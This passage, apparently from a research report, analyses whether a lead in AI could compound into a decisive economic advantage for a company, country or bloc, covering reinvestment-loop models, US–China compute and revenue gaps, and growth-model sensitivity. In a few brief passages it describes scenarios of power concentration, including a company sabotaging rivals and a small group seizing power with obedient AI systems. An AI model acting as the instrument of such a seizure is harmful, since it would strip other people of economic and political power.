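The upper end comes from Eth and Davidson's work on software progress. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about twice a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4. Sytsma supposed that automated research would make this four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after others copy it. These two assumptions reduce the 4.2 to 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5.

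But 0.53 is the amount by which the leader would pull ahead each year, while a multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the technology ratio is 2.7. With a fixed advantage of 0.5 a year, a 10% lead grows to 160-fold in ten years. If a is 0.5 instead, the same lead grows to more than a million-fold. Further catch-up at 20% a year would hold the lead to about 12-fold in the fixed-advantage case, but in the other case the lead would keep growing.

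The equations also set no upper limit on growth. With a at 0.5, a hundredfold technology lead would grow another tenfold every year. When capital adjusts quickly, doubling the quality of technology doubles income even if the bloc adds no hardware. The model limits how widely a bloc can deploy AI, but not how quickly better technology raises production, so the runs with self-reinforcing technology leave out most of the bottlenecks a real economy would face.

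Other leads count as growing but barely grow. In the runs where the lead was formally growing but stayed below a hundredfold, the income ratio averaged only 1.3 after 20 years. A three-month head start with average advantages would produce almost the same ratio without any feedback. The next table shows how long the gap takes to reach a hundredfold when its logarithm grows at a steady rate.

| Growth of the logarithmic gap | From a 10% lead | From a twofold lead | From a fivefold lead |
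|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 78 years | 38 years | 21 years |
| 10% a year | 39 years | 19 years | 11 years |
| 30% a year | 13 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 50% a year | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |

How strongly a lead reinforces itself therefore matters more than whether it is growing. If this feedback is weak, there would be decades in which policy, technology or the growth law could change.

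Catch-up could also become stronger as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that this would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap, though the gap need not be very large. Suppose a is 0.2 when the two are nearly level and falls by 0.05 for each unit of x. If we ignore the other loops, the technology ratio settles at 55. The ratio settles at 7.4 if a falls by 0.1 per unit, and at 2.7 if a falls by 0.2. But catch-up could also fail at very large gaps, as in Benhabib and Spiegel's model.

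### Intervening after the gap has opened

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the point where the income gap passed fivefold, this time with the follower taking countermeasures. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's supply of chips and its ability to build infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

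| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

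When denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, even the strong version delayed it by only 1.3 years on average in the runs with self-reinforcing technology, compared with 6.9 years in the other runs. The figures for the other runs come from just over 80 cases.

The policies probably did poorly against self-reinforcing technology because they were small, so the results are weak evidence that such a lead can't be stopped. Denial lowers a by 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06, depending on its strength, while a can be as high as 0.5. These cuts push a below zero in 4%, 8% and 12% of its positive range, close to the success rates of 3%, 6% and 12%. A policy that lowered a by 0.25 would presumably work far more often, though it is unclear what such a policy would be.

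Sytsma concludes that weaker action taken early does more than stronger action taken late. Early action clearly helps against self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if it began early enough. The conclusion fits the other runs less well, because strong denial still worked in 93% of them at a fivefold gap and its success depended little on timing. A weaker policy that started sooner could hardly do better than that.

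In these simulations the follower restricts the leader, whereas under today's chip controls the leader, the United States, restricts China. In the model, that would widen the hardware gap.

### Would a leader choose to invest more?

The coefficients in the model are fixed, so the follower never responds to falling behind by spending more, and the leader never relaxes. The economists Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled such choices directly in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), in which two firms put effort into shifting the gap between them. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profits, though other effects can outweigh this tendency.

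The reason is that the leader has more at stake than the follower only if the two firms' combined profits are higher when one is ahead than when they are level. Suppose two firms compete hard on price, and each earns 30 when they are level, but the leader earns 100 and the follower 5 when one is far ahead. The leader would lose 70 if the follower caught up, and the follower would gain only 25, so the leader has more reason to spend. Now suppose the firms appeal to different customers, and each earns 50 when they are level, but the leader earns 60 and the follower 20 when one is ahead. The leader would lose 10 and the follower would gain 30, so the follower will tend to try harder.

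Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan studied something closer to the deployment loop in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), where each firm's costs fall as it sells more. They describe conditions for "increasing dominance", in which the firm that is ahead is also more likely to win the next sale. But costs in their model eventually stop falling. Once the leader reaches that minimum, a follower that stays in business can close the cost gap.

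*Investment and Market Dominance* (2001), by Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler, gives more general conditions under which leaders invest more than followers. A saving of $1 per unit is worth $80 to a firm that sells 80 units and $20 to a firm that sells 20. The leader's investment also takes sales from the follower, which gives the follower less reason to invest. The pattern can reverse if further improvements cost the leader more, or if the follower learns from the leader.

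AI has some features that widen leads and others that shrink them. A company can spread the cost of training a model over all its customers, which favours the largest seller. Followers benefit because research problems get harder as the leader advances, and because they can copy the leader's work. Companies with similar models compete on price, which suggests that a clear leader would have a lot to lose if others caught up. Nobody has estimated these effects for AI developers.

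The recent revenue growth of the two largest AI sellers is evidence against the idea that a leader's advantage simply keeps growing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at its end, and reportedly to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Some of the difference is due to accounting, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its share. Even so, Anthropic started far behind OpenAI in revenue and appears to have overtaken it in under two years.

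The two may still be widening their lead over everyone else. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, they earned 89% of the combined revenue of 34 leading AI startups.

### Present gaps between the United States and China

The gaps in income and hardware between the United States and China are much larger than the gap of several months between their best models. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*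 (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest sites, including some still under construction, are in China.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, the best source for comparing investment, puts Chinese spending on AI infrastructure at $139 billion in 2026. The revenue figures below come from You and Bye and from a summary of Rhodium's report, 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

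| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| Investment in data centres and AI infrastructure, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | About 6 |
| Annualised AI revenue, mid-2026 | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $10.7 billion (seven developers) | About 10 |
| Compute at one very large data centre | Colossus 2 | Horinger, 7% as much | About 14 |

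The compute gap between the United States and China seems to be widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The trend in revenue is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold between the start of the year and August, but 鞭牛士Bianews reports that revenue at the Chinese developer Zhipu grew about twentyfold over a similar period, from $74 million to $1.6 billion.

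Chinese investment is also rising quickly. Rhodium Group expects it to grow by 103% in 2026 and 39% in 2027, after 33% in 2025.

### Do these gaps show a reinvestment loop?

The figures do not yet show a reinvestment loop, in which a lead in income causes a lead in hardware, and the hardware lead causes a lead in technology. They show that the United States is ahead in both income and hardware, but other causes could explain much of that.

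Export controls are the most obvious limit on turning income into hardware. Rhodium Group found that the Chinese company Tencent reduced its investment during 2025 because it had trouble getting chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which suggests that Chinese buyers wanted more hardware than they could legally get, and that more income would have bought them little extra.

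AI income is also far too small to pay for the hardware. All generative AI revenue came to about $175 billion a year in June 2026, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. Even if American companies had received all of it and spent it all on data centres, it would have covered less than a quarter of the $800 billion. The rest comes from older businesses, investors and lenders. According to Rhodium Group, five large American technology companies had $191 billion in free cash flow (what remains after operating costs and investment) in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, while their net borrowing rose from $90 billion to $163 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also went from a large surplus to a small deficit.

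Lenders are therefore paying for hardware in expectation of future AI income. Borrowing can build a lead faster than reinvesting revenue could, but it depends on lenders' confidence. If the expected income does not arrive, investment could fall even while the leader is still ahead.

Some of the leaders' income also pays for hardware that rivals can use. OpenAI must give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, The Decoder reports, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and with Google, which develops competing models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These increasingly dominant owners rent much of their capacity to others. The five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world total. Spending AI income on hardware in this way could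 strengthen the American lead over China without strengthening any one AI developer's lead over another.

Followers who publish their models weaken their own loop from deployment to income to hardware. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports that within 20 days of Zhipu releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, 26 other companies were selling access to it on the marketplace OpenRouter, and Zhipu's share of the model's use there had fallen from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. An open developer's models can be widely used while other companies collect most of the income and probably most of the user data.

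The model gives a rough estimate of how strong a reinvestment loop could be at present levels of spending. Sytsma treats a v of 0.1 as equivalent to spending 10% of national income on AI infrastructure. By this loose conversion, spending $800 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion gives a v of 0.027. If leads in technology and hardware would each fade by 15% a year on their own, the loop sustains itself only if p is above about 0.7, which is in the upper part of a range that Sytsma chose without any data. Even with p at its maximum of 1, the logarithmic gap would take about 24 years to double. If spending rose to 10% of national income, it would take about three years.

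## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country outgrows the rest of the world if its share of world output keeps rising until everyone else's is negligible. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argued that the leading country in AI might do this without attacking anyone, though he called his conclusions tentative. His argument concerns whole economies, so it depends on factories, workers and trade as well as on AI research.

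### When an economy can build its own workers

Labour limits growth in modern economies because they can use their output to build more machines but not directly to add more workers. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson traced the acceleration of world output over the past 10,000 years to an earlier loop in which more output supported more people, whose ideas raised output further. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. AI and robots that could do any job would restore the loop, because an economy could then use its output to build more workers.

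Machines that copy themselves would make growth fast, but not superexponential by themselves. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show this with a simple formula for output:

Y = AK + BL

K is the number of machines, L is the number of human workers, A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is the output of one worker. If A is fixed and the economy reinvests a constant share of output, growth settles at a constant rate. If A rises, growth is superexponential, and the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

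If technology (A) is fixed, being larger doesn't make a country grow faster. A country with twice as many machines builds twice as many new ones, so it grows at the same rate as a smaller country that invests the same share of its output. A country that invests a larger share grows faster. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that if an AI system able to do one person's work cost $15,000, investing a fifth of output would produce growth of 30% a year without any technological progress. If we ignore wear and tear, growth in their model is proportional to investment, so a country that invested two fifths would grow at 60%. If it started at half the size of a rival that invested one fifth, it would catch up in about 2.3 years.

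A larger economy grows faster only if its size also gives it better technology. To model this, Erdil and Besiroglu combined an equation like Jones's for research with output Y = AK^θ, where A is now the general level of technology. Growth is hyperbolic if

θ + r > 1

They took r for the American economy as a whole to be 0.32, far below most estimates for AI software. Growth would then be hyperbolic if θ is above 0.68, which makes r + θ greater than 1. If θ is 1, so that doubling the machines doubles output, the sum is 1.32. The acceleration exponent, ε, is then about 0.24 in a model where inputs accumulate out of output, or 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler equation. Both are far below the value of 1 used in Forethought's charts.

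Natural resources might slow growth further. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other resources earn 5% of income and technology improves at a constant rate. Output then grows exponentially, 20 times as fast as technology. If two countries had equal technology and investment, the ratio of their outputs would tend towards the ratio of their resources, whatever their starting sizes. A lasting 10% lead in technology would raise a country's relative output 6.7-fold, because the extra output would be invested in machines that produce still more. If a larger economy also did more research, growth could still accelerate, since the 0.95 share of income earned by other inputs plus the 0.32 contributed by research is above 1.

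### Why most economists expect much less

Most economists do not expect any of this soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast for American growth among 69 economists, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, was 2.5% a year. The working paper of the same name also reports a median of 2.5% among employees of AI companies.

The economists then considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. They expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. They said growth would be limited by slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and work that still needs people. Several added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

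The lack of a precedent is weak evidence, because no economy has ever had machines that could replace all its workers. The other reasons are stronger. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, which suggests they doubt machines will replace people as completely as the growth models assume.

Other estimates also depend heavily on whether AI is assumed to replace people fully or only partly. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists studies in which AI replaces people only partly and raises the level of output by about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. For AI that could do every human task, the Council cites growth of 45% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year by 2100.

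### Why half of world output matters

Davidson begins with countries that neither trade nor copy from each other. Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's and both grow at 3% a year, so the follower is 14 years behind. If both accelerate along the same path, the follower stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large. The largest economy therefore ends up with almost all of world output.

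If countries trade, the comparison is between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson doubts that the United States could negotiate its way from 25% to a majority of world output, because without a deal its share would shrink towards zero.

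A country might outgrow the rest of the world through a lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would be about 73%. With the same relative rise, China's share would go from about 20% today to 67%.

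Britain is a weak guide to how quickly this could happen. An eightfold rise over 400 years takes about 0.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, while the same rise over ten years takes 21. Britain also started so small that it could sell to a world market a hundred times its size. The table shows how long a country with 25% of world output would need to reach 50% if it kept growing faster than everyone else.

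| Extra growth, percentage points a year | Years to go from 25% to half of world output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 110 |
| 3.8 | 29 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 30 | 3.7 |

The 3.8 points come from RAND simulations of how much faster an economy might grow if it widely adopted AI agents. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would need that advantage to itself for three decades, or a much larger one for a few years.

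Today's leader in AI might not be the country that benefits most. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies. In the simulation, the United States stays ahead while AI assists people. Once AI produces on its own, China may narrow the gap or overtake the United States, because the number of AI agents then matters more than the efficiency of each. Davidson similarly thinks China could produce more than half of world output if advanced AI requires a massive industrial build-out.

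An alliance would start closer to outproducing the rest of the world than a single country would. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. The Council of Economic Advisers puts the European Union's share at 14% rather than Davidson's 15%, which would reduce the total to 49.5%.

The threshold of one half is exact only if both sides are equally good at turning output into further growth. The effect of a difference in this productivity depends on ε. The middle column below shows how much the rest of the world would grow by the time a bloc that starts with 60% of output reaches 99%. The last column shows how productive a country with 25% of output must be, relative to the rest of the world, to outgrow it.

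| ε | Growth of the rest before the bloc has 99% | Productivity needed with 25% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 3 times |
| 0.32 | 320-fold | 1.4 times |
| 0.24 | 3,700-fold | 1.3 times |

If ε is 0.24, a bloc with 60% of world output would lose to rivals that were slightly more than 10% more productive. It would also have to grow about 250,000-fold to reach 99%. Trammell and Korinek note that human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. Unless output came to need far less energy, the bloc would probably reach that solar limit first.

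### What it would cost to stop trading

No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other steps carried out in different countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to recreate all of this itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. In that case, a leader that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and would still be on course to outgrow the others.

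The economy would recover sooner if growth were already fast. Recovering from a threefold fall takes about 1.6 doublings, or 48 years for an economy that doubles every 30 years. An economy that doubled every year would need 19 months, and one that doubled every month would need seven weeks. Davidson thinks a leader might accept such a delay, or separate gradually so that its output never fell. It might also threaten to separate in order to negotiate a deal that preserved both trade and its lead.

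His example assumes that both sides lose equally. If a leader with 60% of world output shrank to a third of its former size and the others shrank to half, the two sides would be equal. A leader that depended on one foreign supplier for its chip-making machines could easily lose more than the others. Its threat to stop trading would then be much less believable, and the supplier could demand a large share of the gains.

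### Copying between economies

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Self-copying machines alone don't make a larger economy grow faster than a smaller one, so a larger economy can grow faster only by having better technology, which followers can copy. New technology would spread through trade in physical goods, as well as through the leaks and imitation that help followers in AI.

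AI can supply thinking, but it also needs factories, materials and, at first, human workers, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to direct workers in German factories, for example, as they build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation there, so production would stay spread across the world. American AI companies might still take most of the profit, particularly if there were only one. If several competed, factory owners could keep much more of it.

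A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid many profitable sales. Suppose the leader's output is 60 and everyone else's is 40, and a sale of technology would add 3 to the leader's output and 5 to the others'. Both sides gain, but the leader's share of world output falls from 60% to 58%. A company has a strong incentive to make the sale, because it earns the profit and doesn't bear the loss of the country's future share. In principle the government could charge foreigners for what they learned, but this would take a lot of coordination.

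Davidson doubts that the United States would make this effort in normal circumstances, since it would make Americans poorer in the short run and shut out other democracies. A small group that had seized power might make it, using obedient AI systems to enforce its trade rules. He thinks the most likely route is an American-led alliance that extends today's controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether copying would stop even a determined bloc from exceeding 90% of world output.

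*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that such an alliance could keep its lead. He thought it plausible that growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that the leaders' economies would far outstrip the others' within a decade. At 30% a year against 3%, the leader's economy would grow tenfold relative to the follower's in ten years. If the follower copied the technology after three years and then also grew at 30%, the ratio would only double. The prediction therefore depends on followers going without the technology for most of the decade.

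### Keeping a majority together

If a bloc outgrew the rest of the world, a smaller group within it could then outgrow the other members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. A group of 51 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group.

He gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Members could take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises. A shared ideology such as democracy might unite them against outsiders without giving them a reason to split again. And if the majority were a single country, its government could prevent a breakaway. He finds the last two reasons the most convincing.

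Bargaining is also a problem before the bloc has won. Suppose there are three equal economies, any two of which could outgrow the third. If two agree to split the future equally, the third can offer one of them 60% to change sides. The one left behind can then make a better offer, so no division is stable. The alliance with 50.5% would be especially vulnerable, because it would lose its majority if Australia, with 1.5%, left.

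### Could one company do it?

A company would be better than a country at keeping its technology to itself, but it would start with very little of the world's physical capital. In Davidson's scenario, a company automates AI research first and uses its temporary lead to gain a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's computing hardware, sabotaging rivals or lobbying. It then controls nearly all of the world's thinking power, but to produce more than half of world output, it still needs factories and robots.

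Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its capital copied itself every month, it would have

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The required speed barely depends on the starting amount. Even with $10 trillion, the capital would still have to double about every seven weeks. Davidson estimates that soon after AI matched people at every task, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company's $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months.

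He later decided that the calculation should start after rapid progress in AI software has ended, when the company would have much better AI for designing robots. This makes a doubling time of one month more plausible, though he still considers the outcome unlikely. Governments would also have nine months to notice a private company building an industrial base larger than any country's, and strong security reasons to intervene.

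### Space and permanent leads

The largest unclaimed resources that could outlast a lead in technology are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

Davidson thinks that space could make a temporary technological lead permanent, even if countries claimed resources only in proportion to their output. Suppose a lead gives one country 90% of world output for a while, and it uses that time to claim 90% of the solar system's resources. It would still have about nine times as many resources as all other countries combined after their technology caught up.

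It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim nearly everything. It might do so by getting a head start in a self-reinforcing expansion. If both sides' machines for collecting energy in space double every year and both sides start together, they end up with 60% and 40%. The leader gets 75% if it starts one year earlier and 92% if it starts three years earlier. If the machines doubled monthly, a head start of a few months could be enough. Davidson leaves out military responses, which rivals would have good reason to consider if they expected to lose the solar system permanently.

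### Regions cut off after the last ice age

The closest historical match to separate economies that grow faster as they get larger comes from prehistory. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that more people produce more ideas and that better technology supports more people. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1. World population growth roughly fits this pattern, rising from less than 0.01% a year before farming to about 2% in the 1960s, but then it fell.

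World totals cannot show what happens to separate societies, so Kremer used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had connected several regions. Regions with more land presumably began with more people. By about 1500, when Europeans had restored contact with the Americas, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then mainland Australia and Tasmania. If size did not matter, the chance of the four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

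The table compares Kremer's population densities with the predictions of his model, which he fitted to the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The smallest societies may even have gone backwards. Tasmania was isolated for about 10,000 years, the longest isolation on record according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*. Kremer notes that its people lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of nearby Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

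The evidence for an advantage of size is stronger than the evidence for any particular growth law. The model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, even with Kremer's figure for the Americas, which is at the low end of published estimates. Changing ε to 0.4 would fit the Americas but predict about three times too many people in Australia, though desert could explain some of that. The comparison also covers only a handful of regions, which differed in more than size. Ashraf and Galor (2008) found that populations between the years 1 and 1500 were denser where land was more productive and farming had started earlier.

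These regions match Davidson's opening case, in which nobody trades or copies. Kremer did not expect larger countries to grow faster once technology could spread between them, even if it spread after a very long delay. His example was Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it could use inventions from everywhere. Access to outside inventions also mattered in prehistoric Britain, which fell behind after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. When followers copy after a delay, the gap depends on the length of the delay, not on the size of the country.

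### Industrialisation and catching up

Industrialisation produced a large gap between economies that were in contact. The Council of Economic Advisers says most economies had grown at similarly slow rates for centuries before the industrialising ones pulled ahead. Anthropic (2025) adds that electrification, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing came with a large divergence in living standards.

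This divergence shows that a head start can matter for generations, but unequal exponential growth is enough to explain it. If one country's income grows 1.5% a year for a century while another's doesn't grow, the ratio between them rises 4.4-fold. Growth rates in the leading economies rose when they industrialised and then held steady, whereas Davidson's argument depends on growth rates continuing to rise. Britain never came close to producing half of world output. Its share was about 8% in 1900, when it ruled the world's largest empire, so political dominance may require a much smaller economic lead than outgrowing the rest of the world does.

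Many followers later caught up. Forethought's data show the following incomes per person in 2022, adjusted for inflation.

| Country | Income per person | Share of the American level |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $52,000 | 100% |
| Japan and South Korea | $47,000 each | 90% |
| China | $19,000 | 37% |
| India | $7,000 | 13% |

The European Union grew rich early, but its share of world output still fell. The Council reports that it dropped from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, partly because emerging economies grew faster and partly because many EU members grew slowly.

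Catching up was slow and not guaranteed, as India's position shows. It also happened while the leaders grew slowly and steadily, which gave followers decades to learn. The condition for copying derived earlier implies that a small lead widens if the leader's doubling time is shorter than ε times the half-life of the gap. If copying halved the gap every 20 years and ε were 0.24, a small lead would widen once the leader's output doubled in less than 4.8 years, or grew faster than about 15% a year. Twentieth-century catch-up is therefore reassuring only if growth stays well below that rate or AI also speeds up copying.

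Early use of AI is uneven but extends beyond the country that leads in developing it. Anthropic found that use of its AI was 4.6 times what would be expected from population in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada, and was generally higher in richer countries. If productivity rises with use, rich countries as a group could pull away from poor ones, reversing the convergence of recent decades, without any one country getting far ahead of all the others.

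## How far the answer depends on the returns estimate

Suppose two AI developers have equal compute and have both fully automated their research. The follower is one doubling of efficiency behind, so the lead ratio is 2. How that lead changes depends on the returns to research, r, and on several other inputs, and a plausible change to almost any of them changes the outcome.

### From returns to growth

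For fully automated research, the acceleration exponent is

ε = λ(1 − 1/r)

Tadepalli writes ε as β(r − 1), which helps explain why r alone does not determine it. After adjusting for duplicated work, 1% more cumulative research raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent and the level of technology by 1/β percent. Calculating how much the growth rate rises for each 1% increase in technology therefore requires β or λ as well as r. For example, an r of 1.2 with λ at 1 and an r of 1.5 with λ at 0.5 both give an ε of 1/6.

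The table shows how much the follower must improve before a twofold lead becomes tenfold, if neither developer copies the other or reaches a ceiling. The times assume that the leader's efficiency initially doubles every three months. Tadepalli's and Ho and Whitfill's central figures for recent software progress imply a doubling every eight to nine months, so a three-month doubling assumes that automation has already made progress two and a half to three times as fast. If efficiency initially doubled every six months, each time would be twice as long.

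| r | ε if λ = 1 | Follower's growth | Months | ε if λ = 0.5 | Follower's growth | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.1-fold | 5 | 0.33 | 18-fold | 10 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 6.2-fold | 7 | 0.24 | 75-fold | 14 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 18-fold | 10 | 0.17 | 620-fold | 19 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 620-fold | 19 | 0.08 | 820,000-fold | 37 |
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 42 million-fold | 47 | 0.03 | 4 quadrillion-fold | 94 |
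| 0.96 | −0.04 | never | – | −0.02 | never | – |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | never | – | −0.13 | never | – |

Chan and colleagues cite published central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns in AI software. Across that range, the growth required varies from about sixfold to 820,000-fold. The time required varies much less, from 7 to 37 months, because growth is very fast by the end.

Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether a lead grows or shrinks, but the difference is small at first. By the time the follower has improved a thousandfold, a twofold lead has grown to between 2.4 and 3.0 if r is 1.07, and shrunk to between 1.7 and 1.8 if r is 0.96. If r is 0.8, it has shrunk to 1.14 or 1.35, depending on λ.

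Tadepalli points out that historical data can identify the ratio λ/β but not λ separately, because the level of technology has no natural unit. λ may also not be constant. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative equation by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits the contribution that additional researchers can make at any moment. If that limit is proportional to the level of technology, growth becomes exponential once both developers reach it, and the lead stops widening even though r is above 1.

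### Ceilings, copying and compute

The base case is r = 1.5 and λ = 0.5. With no interference, the lead reaches tenfold after 19 months, by which time the leader has improved about 3,100-fold.

That is 3.5 orders of magnitude, well below Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 for the room left before the ceiling. If the ceiling is six orders of magnitude up, the leader reaches it after 23 months with a lead of about 120-fold. The follower is back within a factor of ten about two months later, so the lead exceeds tenfold for only about six months.

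Now suppose that copying halves the logarithmic gap every year, roughly as some data on open models suggest. For a twofold lead to widen from the start, the leader's doubling time must be below

half-life × (1 − 2^(−ε)) / ln 2

In the base case, the lead grows only when the doubling time is below 1.9 months. The doubling time starts at three months, so the lead shrinks at first. It falls to about 1.85-fold after nine months, then recovers as growth speeds up, but is only 4.7-fold when the leader reaches the ceiling, a millionfold improvement. Without a ceiling, the lead would reach tenfold after 24 months, but the leader would have to improve 26 million-fold. Copying delays the tenfold lead by only five months, but it multiplies the improvement required by more than 8,000. Copying or the ceiling on its own would still allow a tenfold lead, but together they prevent it.

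*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives some evidence that developers catch up where they are weak. When a developer was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category of tasks, its next releases improved by 4.8 points more in that category. The relationship was positive for 10 of 12 developers. But developers caught up mainly where their own scores were low, rather than where a rival was unusually strong. They may have been fixing their own weaknesses more than copying rivals, so the 4.8 points are not an estimate of the catch-up rate.

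More compute helps a follower much more reliably. Without copying, the follower needs 26% more compute than the leader to overtake eventually in the base case, and 39% more if r is 1.9. With twice the leader's compute, the follower catches up in seven to eight months if λ is 0.5, and in three to four months if λ is 1. These times barely change as r varies between 1.07 and 1.9, because the follower catches up before the leader's acceleration makes much difference.

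A shortage of compute for experiments could override r altogether. Ho and Whitfill's baseline formula gives experiments two thirds of the weight, which changes the exponent to

ε = λ(1/3 − 1/r)

In the base case, the bottleneck changes ε from 1/6 to −1/6. Even with r at 1.9 and λ at 1, a twofold lead would shrink to 1.2 by the time the follower had improved a thousandfold. Without the bottleneck, the same lead would widen to tenfold by the time the follower had improved sixfold.

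### Which changes alter the outcome

The table below starts from the base case with copying and a ceiling, and changes one input at a time. An outcome is decisive if the lead reaches tenfold before the leader reaches the ceiling. Otherwise, it is converging if the lead is smaller when the leader reaches the ceiling than it was at the start, and persistent but bounded if the lead is larger. The tenfold threshold is arbitrary, and a tenfold lead in efficiency would not necessarily allow anything like the world domination Bostrom describes.

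| Change to the base case | What happens to the lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7-fold at the ceiling | Persistent but bounded |
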